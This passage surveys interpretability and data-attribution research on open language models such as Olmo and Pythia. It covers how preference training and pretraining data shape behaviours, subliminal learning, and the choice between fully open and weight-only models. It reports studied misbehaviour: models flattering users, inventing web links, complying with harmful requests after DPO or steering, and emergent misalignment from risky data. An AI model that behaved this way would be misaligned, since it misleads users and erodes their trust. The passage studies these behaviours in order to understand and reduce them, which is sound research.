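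The more specific version revealed behaviours that researchers would be unlikely to test for. After DPO, the model flattered users who made grand but meaningless claims about physics, invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects, and wrote a particular kind of crude fan fiction. The groups of training examples linked to such behaviours often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

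Bhalla and colleagues tested the approach on traits they had planted. After they rewrote 5% of the training data to mention goblins, the model mentioned them in about half of its answers. Several changes to the training sharply reduced these mentions, including reward shaping, which lowers the reward in proportion to how strongly a response shows the unwanted trait. Reward shaping was also the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests without losing the gains in general ability.

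The unplanned behaviours were harder to undo. For the flattery, the invented links, the fan fiction and a tendency to recognise benchmark questions, even the best intervention lowered the average only somewhat, and only the drop in links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan fiction examples from the preference data did not stop DPO from making the behaviour more common. Bhalla and colleagues then found many more such examples in the data from Olmo's supervised stage. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour at that stage and that other, related preference pairs strengthened it.

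Goodfire's sycophancy result seems to contradict that of Blank and colleagues, but the two groups measured sycophancy differently. On several general benchmarks, Goodfire found that the SFT model was already highly sycophantic and that DPO on the same preference data changed little. Blank and colleagues tested only whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure.

### Predicting changes in values

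In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict a broader change. After each stage of post-training, they measured which values Olmo 3 7B Instruct favoured when a question set two against each other. Safety-related values gained importance during SFT and lost it during DPO.

For the DPO stage, the researchers tried to predict which of 265 values would rise or fall, using the preference data alone and without running DPO. They computed a direction in activation space for each value, then ranked the values by how far the average preference pair (preferred response minus rejected response) points along that direction. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.741, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A sample of 1% of the pairs gave similar results.

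Most of the change, however, came from the model refusing less. A model can show many of the values, such as respect for intellectual property, by refusing a request, so these values fall together when refusals do. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method is probably picking up this simpler change. Much of the correlation over 265 values may therefore reflect a single successful prediction, that the model would refuse less.

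A further experiment with an older preference dataset shows that such predictions can fail. The preferred responses in that dataset were safer than the rejected ones, so training was predicted to make Olmo safer, but it became less safe. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that even the preferred responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. The same pair of responses can therefore make one model safer and another less safe.

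### Broad behaviours that survive filtering

Filtering has so far worked mostly on preference pairs that reward compliance where the model would otherwise refuse. Another experiment from 2026 tested whether it also works for an assistant's broad habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. The researchers used Olmo 3 7B and the supervised data for its Think version. To save compute, they trained a LoRA correction from the base model on about 25,000 examples, 1% of that data.

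Researchers ranked the preference training examples for each behaviour with EK-FAC, activation differences, a probe and a language-model judge, then trained again without the top 10% or 25%. Whichever ranking they used, this generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing the same number of random examples did.

The methods themselves weren't broken. As a check, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones, and had each method choose 6,000 to remove:

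| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

When one recognisable kind of example was the cause, every method beat random removal, and the judge was almost perfect. Most habits have no such separate source in Olmo 3's supervised data. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced most of the behaviours. So did training after the researchers deleted all the bold type from the examples, though a reader's quick attempt to repeat this suggests that removing bold type from the right part of the data does help.

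Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and when the researchers supplemented the coding-only data with the examples ranked highest for refusal, the model refused again.

The researchers' best guess is that most of these habits already exist in the base model as part of an assistant character, and that almost any supervised data brings this character out. This is plausible because Olmo 3's midtraining included instruction data. To test it, they cut off the Think model's answers just before a habit appeared and let the base model continue. The base model showed most of the habits but rarely refused requests or validated the user's feelings, so the supervised stage seems to have taught these two.

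Repeating the supervised stage from a checkpoint before midtraining, with four times as much training, produced mostly the same habits. The results of training on narrow data now differed more from those of training on the full data, so midtraining probably accounts for some but not all of the effect.

The experiment was also much smaller than Ai2's own training. On the researchers' test of whether a model behaves like an assistant, their version succeeded in 49% of cases and the published Think model in 98%. A longer run might teach some habits that the short one only brought out, and filtering could work better for those. The result concerns supervised data, so it doesn't contradict Xiao and Aranguri, who removed preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues brought the rates of bold type and other formatting after DPO most of the way back to those of the SFT model by ignoring certain tokens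 during training, but targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others as well.

### Why the data alone do not give a cause

Every attribution method ranks all the examples, so some example always comes first, even if the behaviour has nothing to do with the dataset. A high rank is therefore a hypothesis, and the researcher has to test it by retraining the model without the top examples and comparing it with one retrained without randomly chosen examples. Having the dataset makes this test possible.

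The test can also fail when the data did cause the behaviour. Suppose 200,000 examples each show a polite assistant, and any 5,000 of them are enough to make the model polite. The leave-one-out influence of each example is then close to zero, and removing the top 50,000 changes nothing because 150,000 remain. Removing all 200,000 would show that they caused the politeness, but only if the model hadn't already learned to be polite from its pretraining text.

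Some behaviours may not come from particular examples that researchers could remove. Parikh found almost no preferred responses that recommend the brands Olmo 3 came to favour during DPO, and the model's bias towards them may come from many small differences between responses on other topics.

The effect of the examples also depends on the starting weights. Xiao and Aranguri can therefore conclude that DPO with their 30,000 pairs raised this SFT checkpoint's rate of compliance, but not that the pairs created the mechanism behind it.

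Some evidence suggests that the preference pairs did not create the behaviour. When researchers added the averaged behaviour vector to the activations of the SFT model, which was not trained on the preference pairs, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on requests with an added formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one. The SFT model could therefore already respond to this direction, and the preference pairs explain only why DPO moved the model along it. To find out how the model came to respond to it, researchers would have to apply the same methods to the supervised data and the pretraining corpus.

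## Pretraining checkpoints in Pythia and OLMo: when mechanisms form

OLMo 2 could already respond to the direction behind its harmful answers before preference training. To find out when it gained this ability, researchers need checkpoints saved during pretraining. In developmental analysis, they repeat one measurement, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of removing a latent, on many checkpoints from the same run. Barez and colleagues list the questions this method is meant to answer, including whether abilities develop in sudden transitions and which stages come before a given mechanism.

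Suppose removing a certain direction lowers a model's accuracy on some task by 0 points at step 10,000, 0 at step 20,000, 30 at step 30,000 and 31 at step 40,000. The model began to rely on the direction between steps 20,000 and 30,000, but these numbers don't show whether the change took 10,000 steps or 50. If the developer also published the training text in order, the researcher can read all the text the model was trained on in that interval. The cause may be some of that text, a change in the learning rate, or the accumulated effect of earlier text.

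With only a base model and its instruction-tuned version, a researcher can measure once at the end of pretraining and once after post-training. In the example, the researcher would know only the 31, which is equally consistent with the mechanism forming in the first thousand steps or the last thousand.

### What Pythia and OLMo publish

The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, in 2023. Each model has 154 checkpoints, taken at step 0 (the random weights), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run covers about 300 billion. EleutherAI also published the shuffled text in the order it was used for training.

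Ai2's runs are longer than Pythia's. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3 up to step 1,413,814, and separate checkpoints from midtraining and the long-document stage. Dense checkpoints also exist for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses 97 of them from the main stage, about 7,000 steps apart, to test whether a model acquires a fact for several tasks at once.

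The beginning of training is harder to study in Ai2's models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the earliest checkpoints that researchers can download for three models with about a billion active parameters:

| Model | Tokens read by the first checkpoint after training starts | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | 0.0007% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 0.07% |
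| OLMoE | 20 billion | 0.4% |

The study measured ten checkpoints of each model. Among other things, it looked for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the same token will follow again. These heads, and simpler ones that attend to the previous token, formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in all three models. A mechanism that OLMoE acquired at 0.3% would already be present in its first public checkpoint, so researchers could not tell from the public checkpoints how abruptly it formed. Another kind of head, which attends mostly to the start of the text, formed later, at times that differed between the models by a factor of ten or more.

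### Following a latent through 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) adapted the crosscoder, which gave Gemma's base and chat versions a common dictionary, to follow latents through pretraining. They trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, both at a middle layer. Each latent has a separate direction for every checkpoint. If the length of its direction is close to zero at step 500 and large at step 5,000, the latent formed between those steps.

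This reading depends on the penalty used to train the crosscoder. An L1 penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero, as it did in the Gemma crosscoder, which would make a latent seem to form later than it did. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activity, so it shrinks the directions less. They also trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent is active. On average, the probes' errors had a correlation of −0.87 with the length of the latent's direction, so the length is a reasonable measure of how clearly the model represents the concept.

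Some latents were already present in the random weights at step 0. They weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly, and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Directions from before and after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular. Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and their loss approached the lowest value possible using only those frequencies.

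More complex latents tended to form later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 latents and found that the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time each latent peaked, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for latents of known types. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction latents and latents that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

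That is much later than the induction heads in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which appear at about step 3,000, or 2.1% of Pythia's training. The two results are compatible because the earlier date is for attention heads in a model with a billion parameters, and the later one is for latents that satisfy a fixed rule in one layer of a larger model. A date for "induction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

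To connect latents with behaviour, Ge and colleagues tested whether Pythia-160M continues "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is". Latents for plural nouns contributed first, and latents that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" became important later. Removing a few dozen latents disrupted the task. The tasks are simple, and the crosscoder takes more compute with every added checkpoint. The study uses all 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000, but its last eight are about 14,000 steps apart, so a late change that looks gradual could have been abrupt.

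### Latents that matter only for a while

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints but measured what each latent contributes to a task. They studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B, and chose four checkpoints of each where accuracy on grammar tests or the model's activations changed sharply. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints.

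For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would shift the model from the correct word to the wrong one, which they call its indirect effect (IE). They then compared the checkpoints:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / (sum of |IE| over the three checkpoints)

If the effects of a latent at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, its RelIE values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. These are some of the results for Pythia 1B:

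| What the latent responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents for particular word fragments gave way to latents for grammatical categories. The model's grammar score rose from about chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion and then stayed level, while its latents continued to change. The third latent in the table contributed to the task at 4 billion tokens but not at the end of training, so a researcher with only the final weights would have no reason to suspect it had once contributed.

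In BLOOM, latents that at first responded to one language later merged into latents shared by several, though less so for Hindi and Arabic. Bayazit and colleagues trained the Pythia and OLMo crosscoders on text from those models' own pretraining data, but for BLOOM they used a different corpus, mixed to match the languages in BLOOM's pretraining data.

Bayazit and colleagues caution that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose. In Pythia, almost 99% of training falls between the last two checkpoints, so a latent specific to the final one could have formed at nearly any time. The IE values are estimated from gradients, which doesn't strictly establish that a latent causes the behaviour, and people had to decide what each latent responds to.

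### Dates read from a model's answers

Many developmental studies date an ability by when the model first gives the right answer. That answer depends on the output matrix, which training changes too. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) write the change in a token's score between two checkpoints as:

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Here h is the last activation and w is the token's row in the matrix. A score can improve because h carries more information, because w has changed, or for both reasons.

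They found that activations often carried information before the model's output reflected it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. They also fitted a crosscoder, a method that needs only the weights here, to the output matrices of 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. The Pythia matrices changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. In OLMo 2, the largest change came at a similar fraction of training, between 1% and 3%, but could not be distinguished from chance (p = 0.12).

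Correlations between checkpoints can't show what sets this timing, so He and colleagues trained four small models of 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data in the original order. Three runs differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. The matrix's latents typically peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32 when it learned at a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate and four times the normal rate, respectively. The gap between what a probe could read and what the model answered also closed sooner when the matrix learned faster. The fourth run halved the learning-rate warmup, which didn't change when the latents peaked.

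All four runs used identical data, so recent training text can't explain why an ability appeared earlier in one run than in another. Each condition had a single run. The output matrix makes up 42% of these small models' parameters, compared with about 10% of Pythia 1B's, so the effect may be weaker in larger models. It also fades after early training, so it affects claims about the first few per cent of a run more than claims about the rest.

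### Subliminal learning through pretraining

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. For example, one model organism came to prefer cats after training on number sequences. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, suggested that it requires the two models to share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using base models whose training histories are public.

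A teacher model fine-tuned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with "dog" wrote number sequences, and a student model trained on 10,000 of them. A control student trained on numbers written by the original model, before fine-tuning. Transfer is the probability the student gives to "dog" minus the probability the control gives it. It occurred between models with different starting weights, data order, training corpora, sizes and architectures, though much more weakly than between copies of the same model.

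Tang and colleagues then repeated the experiment at 15 checkpoints of several Pythia-160M runs, from step 25,000 to the end. Transfer was weak at first and rose sharply later, though the timing and size of the rise varied between runs. The teachers had learned the preference almost perfectly even at the early checkpoints, so a weak preference in the teachers doesn't explain the weak early transfer.

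To see whether the teacher or the student was the limiting factor, they paired every teacher with every student from 13 checkpoints between step 75,000 and the end. In the original Pythia-160M, numbers from the step-85,000 teacher worked better on later students than on a student from its own checkpoint. That checkpoint was a better teacher than student, which testing a single pair of models couldn't have shown. The product of one value for the teacher checkpoint and one for the student, corrected for how close the two are in training, explained at least 95% of the variation in each Pythia grid of teacher-student pairs.

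The sharp late rise disappeared with another training method, in which the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Transfer was present by step 4,000. The ability to pass on a preference appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire one between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The teachers also learned their preference differently in this experiment, so the student's training method may not be the only reason transfer appeared earlier.

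### Differences between random seeds

Tang and colleagues also asked what in the numbers carries the preference. They took number sequences from the unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw, following how often the biased teacher began its sequences with each number. This removes any pattern in the order of the numbers. The share of transfer that survives is:

retention = (p_random draws − p_control) / (p_teacher's sequences − p_control)

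For dogs in Pythia-160M, the three probabilities are 0.459, 0.011 and 0.730, so retention is 0.448 / 0.719, or 62%. Across four animals and three Pythia-160M models, it ranged from 40% to 92%. For elephants in OLMo models with a billion parameters, it was lower:

| Pretraining run | Retention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, default seed | 5% | 4% to 7% |
| Dolma, second seed | 36% | 22% to 55% |
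| Dolma, third seed | 28% | 25% to 32% |
| DCLM, a different corpus | 27% | 19% to 37% |

The first three models were trained on the same corpus with different random seeds, and their results differ by a factor of seven. A researcher who had only the default Dolma run and the DCLM run would probably conclude that DCLM makes number frequencies five times as important. Using the second Dolma seed instead, she would conclude the reverse, and with the third, that the corpus makes no difference. The intervals reflect only differences between ways of fine-tuning the teacher within one pretraining run, so the interval of 4% to 7% doesn't show what another seed would give.

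Most developmental studies have one run per model size, so a difference between Pythia and OLMo could come from chance as easily as from their data or architecture. The comparison of retention has the same weakness and also uses different animals and training settings for the two families. Retention also changed within a single run, falling for dogs in Pythia-160M from about 100% at steps 115,000 and 125,000 to 62% at the end.

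Additional seeds are useful only if they are labeled correctly. Three models in PolyPythia, a collection of further Pythia runs, were supposed to have different starting weights from the original. Tang and colleagues compared the checkpoints at steps 0 and 1 and found that the step 1 weights exactly matched the original's, so the different starting weights had been lost. They had to train new models to separate the effect of starting weights from the effect of data order.

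### Retraining with changed data

Testing whether particular text caused a change requires another training run. The most direct test in a fully open model replaced "Okay" with "chicken" in Olmo 3's midtraining data and trained again from the same checkpoint, but it covers only a late stage. The closest experiment for the main stage of pretraining is by Tang and colleagues, who trained Pythia-160M from scratch on DCLM instead of the Pile.

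The experiments where students learn from the teacher's probabilities used these models. In all 33 grids, which covered models with the same or different starting weights, data order and corpus, a teacher from step 2,000 could pass its preference to students from later checkpoints, while later teachers passed almost nothing to a step-2,000 student. The order in which the two abilities formed therefore doesn't depend on the Pile. Swapping the whole corpus doesn't show which texts matter. To find that out, researchers would have to resume training from a checkpoint just before the change and leave out one kind of text, with removal of random text as the control.

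Such runs need a control trained with the same version of the code. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original seeds and data order, but on a newer version of the training code. Subliminal learning improved much less over pretraining than in the original run. The newer code lowers the learning rate until the last step, whereas the old code reaches the minimum at about step 115,000. A rerun on the old code showed the same pattern as the original. A researcher who used the new code to train on edited data and compared the results with the published Pythia checkpoints could have mistaken the effect of the code for an effect of the data.

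### Whether the order holds in other models

Model size alone can change what a model learns and when. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how OLMo 2 learns to label a new item from labelled examples in the prompt. From the first checkpoint measured, both the 1B and the 7B model could copy a label that occurs twice. They next learned not to copy a label when every label occurs only once, the 7B model by 42 billion tokens and the 1B model between 315 and 839 billion. Finally, the 7B model learned to retrieve the label for the right class by 630 billion tokens, but the 1B model never did. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints, so it gave no information about the order in which these abilities form.

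*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is designed to compare the order of learning across model families, using about 20 checkpoints for each of nine models from OLMo, Pythia and LLM360, another open project. It leaves out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they perform too poorly. This excludes Pythia-160M, the source of much of the detailed evidence on latents and subliminal learning.

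Outsiders have no series of pretraining checkpoints for Llama or Qwen. They can check whether the finished base models have a mechanism that formed early in OLMo. Finding it would make a similar history more plausible but wouldn't show when the mechanism formed, since the training data, learning rate and random seed can all affect the timing. A developer could let outsiders date mechanisms by releasing checkpoints, even without the training data. Arcee AI did this on a small scale with TrueBase, but the 7 trillion tokens of training between that checkpoint and the final base model are more than 20 times Pythia's entire training run.

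## Deployed models or transparent ones, and what a cross-check shows

Outsiders can tell when in training a mechanism formed in OLMo or Pythia but not in Llama or Qwen, so researchers must choose which kind of model to study. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that the choice depends on the research question. Open weights are enough for testing what a model does and comparing it with others, because the researcher knows exactly which version she is running. For research on a model's internals, open weights are "sometimes" enough. Questions about how training data affects behaviour often also require the data, checkpoints or gradients. Michaelov and colleagues recommend using models with complete information about design and training where possible.

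### Reasons to study weight-only models

The best reason to study a weight-only model is that people use it. If a researcher finds a way to switch off refusal in Llama, the finding matters for products that run on Llama, even if she can't explain how the mechanism formed. Michaelov and colleagues make a similar point about closed products. They advise researchers interested in AI's effects on society to study the systems people use, and note that a single demonstration of a harmful behaviour can matter immediately.

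Even weight-only models are partly substitutes for the most capable models, which are closed. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

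Weight-only models are also easier to work with. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, covers 12 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, six base and six instruction-tuned. Its experiments used one software library, TransformerLens, and a single graphics processor. Researchers without such hardware can get free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models through the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States or its European counterpart. These advantages come from the models' popularity, and the same methods work on OLMo once someone has adapted the software.

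Figures on which models researchers use most are incomplete. Miller and colleagues counted papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed a model's weights and found 66 for Mistral, 58 for Llama 2, 50 for Llama 3 and 49 for GPT-2. The other four families had 35 between them. None of the eight families is fully open, so the count doesn't show how often researchers use fully open models such as Pythia. They chose the families partly by downloads and benchmark rankings, which favours models that are already popular.

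### Reasons to study fully open models

A researcher who uses a fully open model can test claims about where a mechanism came from. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model includes understanding its training data or procedures, so weights alone are not enough to call it open source. Before she explains a result, she can also search the public training data for benchmark questions and leave out any she finds. With Qwen2.5-Math, researchers had to infer contamination from the model's answers.

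Models described as fully open don't all come with the same material. The *Openness Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-V2 the same score, 89 out of 100. It awards points for access to the weights, training data and training method, and for their licences, but none for intermediate checkpoints. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a researcher can find out when in training a mechanism formed.

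### The gap in ability

The largest recent attempt at a strong fully open model is K2 Horizon, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). MBZUAI (2026) announced it on 3 September as a family of six models with public weights, code, data and methods. But according to the model card for the largest, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) has released only the final checkpoint and will publish the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints later.

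Artificial Analysis gives that model a score of 18 on its list of open models, compared with 32 for GLM-5.3, one of the strongest weight-only models. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, although it has 27 billion parameters and K2 Horizon has 375 billion, of which it uses 23 billion per token. So the best fully open models seem to be well behind. But an Ai2 researcher writing in the newsletter Interconnects AI warns that averages over many tests can hide a very different result on one of them. The institute's own comparison with two weight-only models shows how much the gap varies:

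| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of software tools (Toolathlon Verified) | 65.3% | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2% | 77.9% | 65.2% |
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0% | 41.1% | 39.0% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 8.6% | 20.9% | 3.7% |

At the sizes that most interpretability researchers use, the performance gap between fully open and weight-only models is smaller. *Apertus 1.5* compares its 8-billion-parameter model with three fully open and two weight-only models of similar size, and reports that it follows instructions best. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that its fully open model, with 2.8 billion active parameters, matches or beats both kinds of model at that scale. The Instella-MoE release includes checkpoints from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, which few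 developers other than Ai2 publish. Both comparisons come from the models' own developers.

Larger models are harder to study whether or not their data is public. Many of them, including K2 Horizon and GLM, are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of a layer's many small MLPs, called experts, to process each token. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation can change which experts later layers pick, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the new route. The largest models' extra ability therefore helps mainly when the task is too hard for a small model.

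### When a finding reappears and when it doesn't

A researcher can also study both kinds of model. If the same procedure finds a direction that controls some behaviour in both Llama and OLMo, the finding doesn't depend on an undisclosed choice that only Meta made. This inference is weaker if one model was trained on the other's output. Qwen3-32B helped generate the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, so a trait shared by those two models may have passed from Qwen to Olmo. Pythia is better for checking the influence of chatbot text, as in the test of whether base models refuse, but it is much less capable.

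If the direction doesn't appear in OLMo, the cause may be the data, the training recipe, the architecture or OLMo's ability at the task, and the cross-check can't show which. The Llama and OLMo controls for memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math had this weakness, since neither model had improved much under spurious rewards.

A failed cross-check is therefore weak evidence about the first model. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from an SAE or other simplified stand-in for a network may still exist in the network itself. The same applies when OLMo stands in for Llama. Finding no sign of deception in OLMo is no reason to consider Llama safe.

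A researcher comparing two models can rule out some explanations for their differences. Testing only questions that both models answer correctly reduces the effect of ability. Choosing models whose differences are public also helps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* includes Crystal and Amber, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. Crystal's training data leans towards code and Amber's towards ordinary language. If they learn something in a different order, the data is an obvious possible cause, and researchers can examine it.

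### The convergence gap in six pairs of models

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, applied one measurement to six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Five are weight-only (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), and the sixth is OLMo 2 7B. The measurement shows how late in the network a model settles on its next token. Zhou reads a distribution p_l over possible next tokens from each layer l and compares it with the model's final distribution p_L:

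convergence gap at layer l = KL(p_l ‖ p_L) = Σ p_l · ln(p_l / p_L)

Suppose a late layer gives "is" and "are" 50% each, and the model's final output gives them 90% and 10%. The gap at that layer is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the layer had already reached 90% and 10%, the gap would be zero. In all six pairs, the instruction-tuned model had the larger gap in the late layers.

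This could happen simply because post-training made the final predictions more confident, and so farther from those of earlier layers. Zhou therefore matched tokens on which the two versions ended with similar confidence, a similar spread of probabilities and a similar lead of the first choice over the second. The instruction-tuned models' late gap was still larger by 0.43 nats with the logit lens, and by 0.76 with a tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. Two measures that don't use the final prediction were consistent with this. For example, the most probable token changed about 0.2 more times per position in the remaining layers of the instruction-tuned models.

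The chat format explains part of the difference. In four pairs, Zhou had the instruction-tuned model write a continuation and then ran the same tokens through both versions. The instruction-tuned models' late gap was larger by 1.18 nats with the chat format and by 0.55 nats without it.

When the base models wrote the text, the differences fell to 0.61 and 0.43 nats. After matching for confidence, they fell to 0.03 and 0.01, with intervals that include zero. Zhou gives this last comparison little weight because the matching was less exact than planned. Even so, it is unclear whether instruction-tuned models settle later on all text or mainly on the kind of text they write themselves.

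To locate the difference, Zhou exchanged the MLPs of the two versions in early, middle or late layers, covering about 40% of the network each time. The late layers had the largest effect. The table shows how exchanging them changed the gap in the last fifth of the network, in nats:

| Pair | Instruction-tuned MLPs in the base model | Base MLPs in the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.61 | −0.82 |
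| Qwen3 4B | +0.49 | −1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.31 | −0.29 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.12 | −0.27 |

Zhou left DeepSeek out because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Random changes of matched size had almost no effect (+0.003 on average), so the late layers aren't sensitive to just any disturbance. But in a second set of runs, the average effect of putting instruction-tuned MLPs into the base model fell from +0.34 to +0.07, with an interval that includes zero. Putting base MLPs into the instruction-tuned model still had a clear effect. The late MLPs seem to contribute to the delay in instruction-tuned models, but the evidence that they can produce it in a base model is weak.

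The delay appears in all five model families, including OLMo 2, so it is not peculiar to one developer. Its strength varies a lot, and the study can't show why. The two strongest effects are in the two smallest models, which are also the newest, so model size, age and training recipe are all possible reasons. Zhou compared only the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2. Ai2's checkpoints from between the two could show which stage of post-training caused the delay.

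### Agreement between models and controlled training

Agreement across six pairs is weaker evidence for a claim about training than six independent confirmations would be, because developers use many of the same methods and often train on text from the same few models. Even OLMo 2's preference data contains responses written by other developers' models. If text written by GPT models caused the delay and all six developers had trained on some, every pair would show the delay, and so would a seventh. The same would be true if the cause were the chat format or supervised fine-tuning in general, so adding pairs wouldn't help to choose between these explanations.

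A controlled experiment could test whether the source of the training answers causes late settling. A researcher could fine-tune two copies of the OLMo 2 base model with the same prompts, settings and random seed, using answers written by people for one and by a language model for the other. If only the second copy settled late, the difference in answers would be the cause. That would be stronger evidence about training than agreement among any number of weight-only pairs. However, the experiment would cover only one starting model, another seed might give a different result, and Llama's delay could still have a different cause.

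### Using both kinds of model in turn

Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence by finding an effect in a model that people use, testing its origin in a fully open one, and then testing a prediction in the first model. Nguyen's coin-flip study took the first two steps. It found a bias towards harmless tasks in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and traced it to DPO in the Olmo Instruct pipeline.

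For the third step, a researcher could take the Llama 3 base weights, apply the same supervised training to two copies, and run DPO on one with Olmo's Instruct data and on the other with its Think data. If Nguyen is right that ranked chat responses create the bias, only the first copy should become biased. If both copies do, or neither does, Nguyen's explanation for Olmo doesn't carry over to Llama.

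Blank and colleagues ran a similar experiment on sycophancy. They trained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which descends from Meta's Llama 3.1 base, on Olmo 3's preference data and saw the same rise. Their result holds for Llama's base weights, but Meta may have made its own Instruct model sycophantic in another way.

To learn about Meta's finished model, a researcher needs a new prediction that she can check in its activations or answers. Zhou has already measured that Llama Instruct settles late, so predicting that would not help. But if retraining OLMo 2 showed that the chat format causes the delay, and that the delay is largest in the first few tokens of a reply, she could check whether Llama Instruct shows the same pattern. If Llama's delay is spread evenly, the two models probably acquired it differently. If it is also concentrated at the start, a common cause is more likely, though Meta's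 training might have produced the same pattern in another way.
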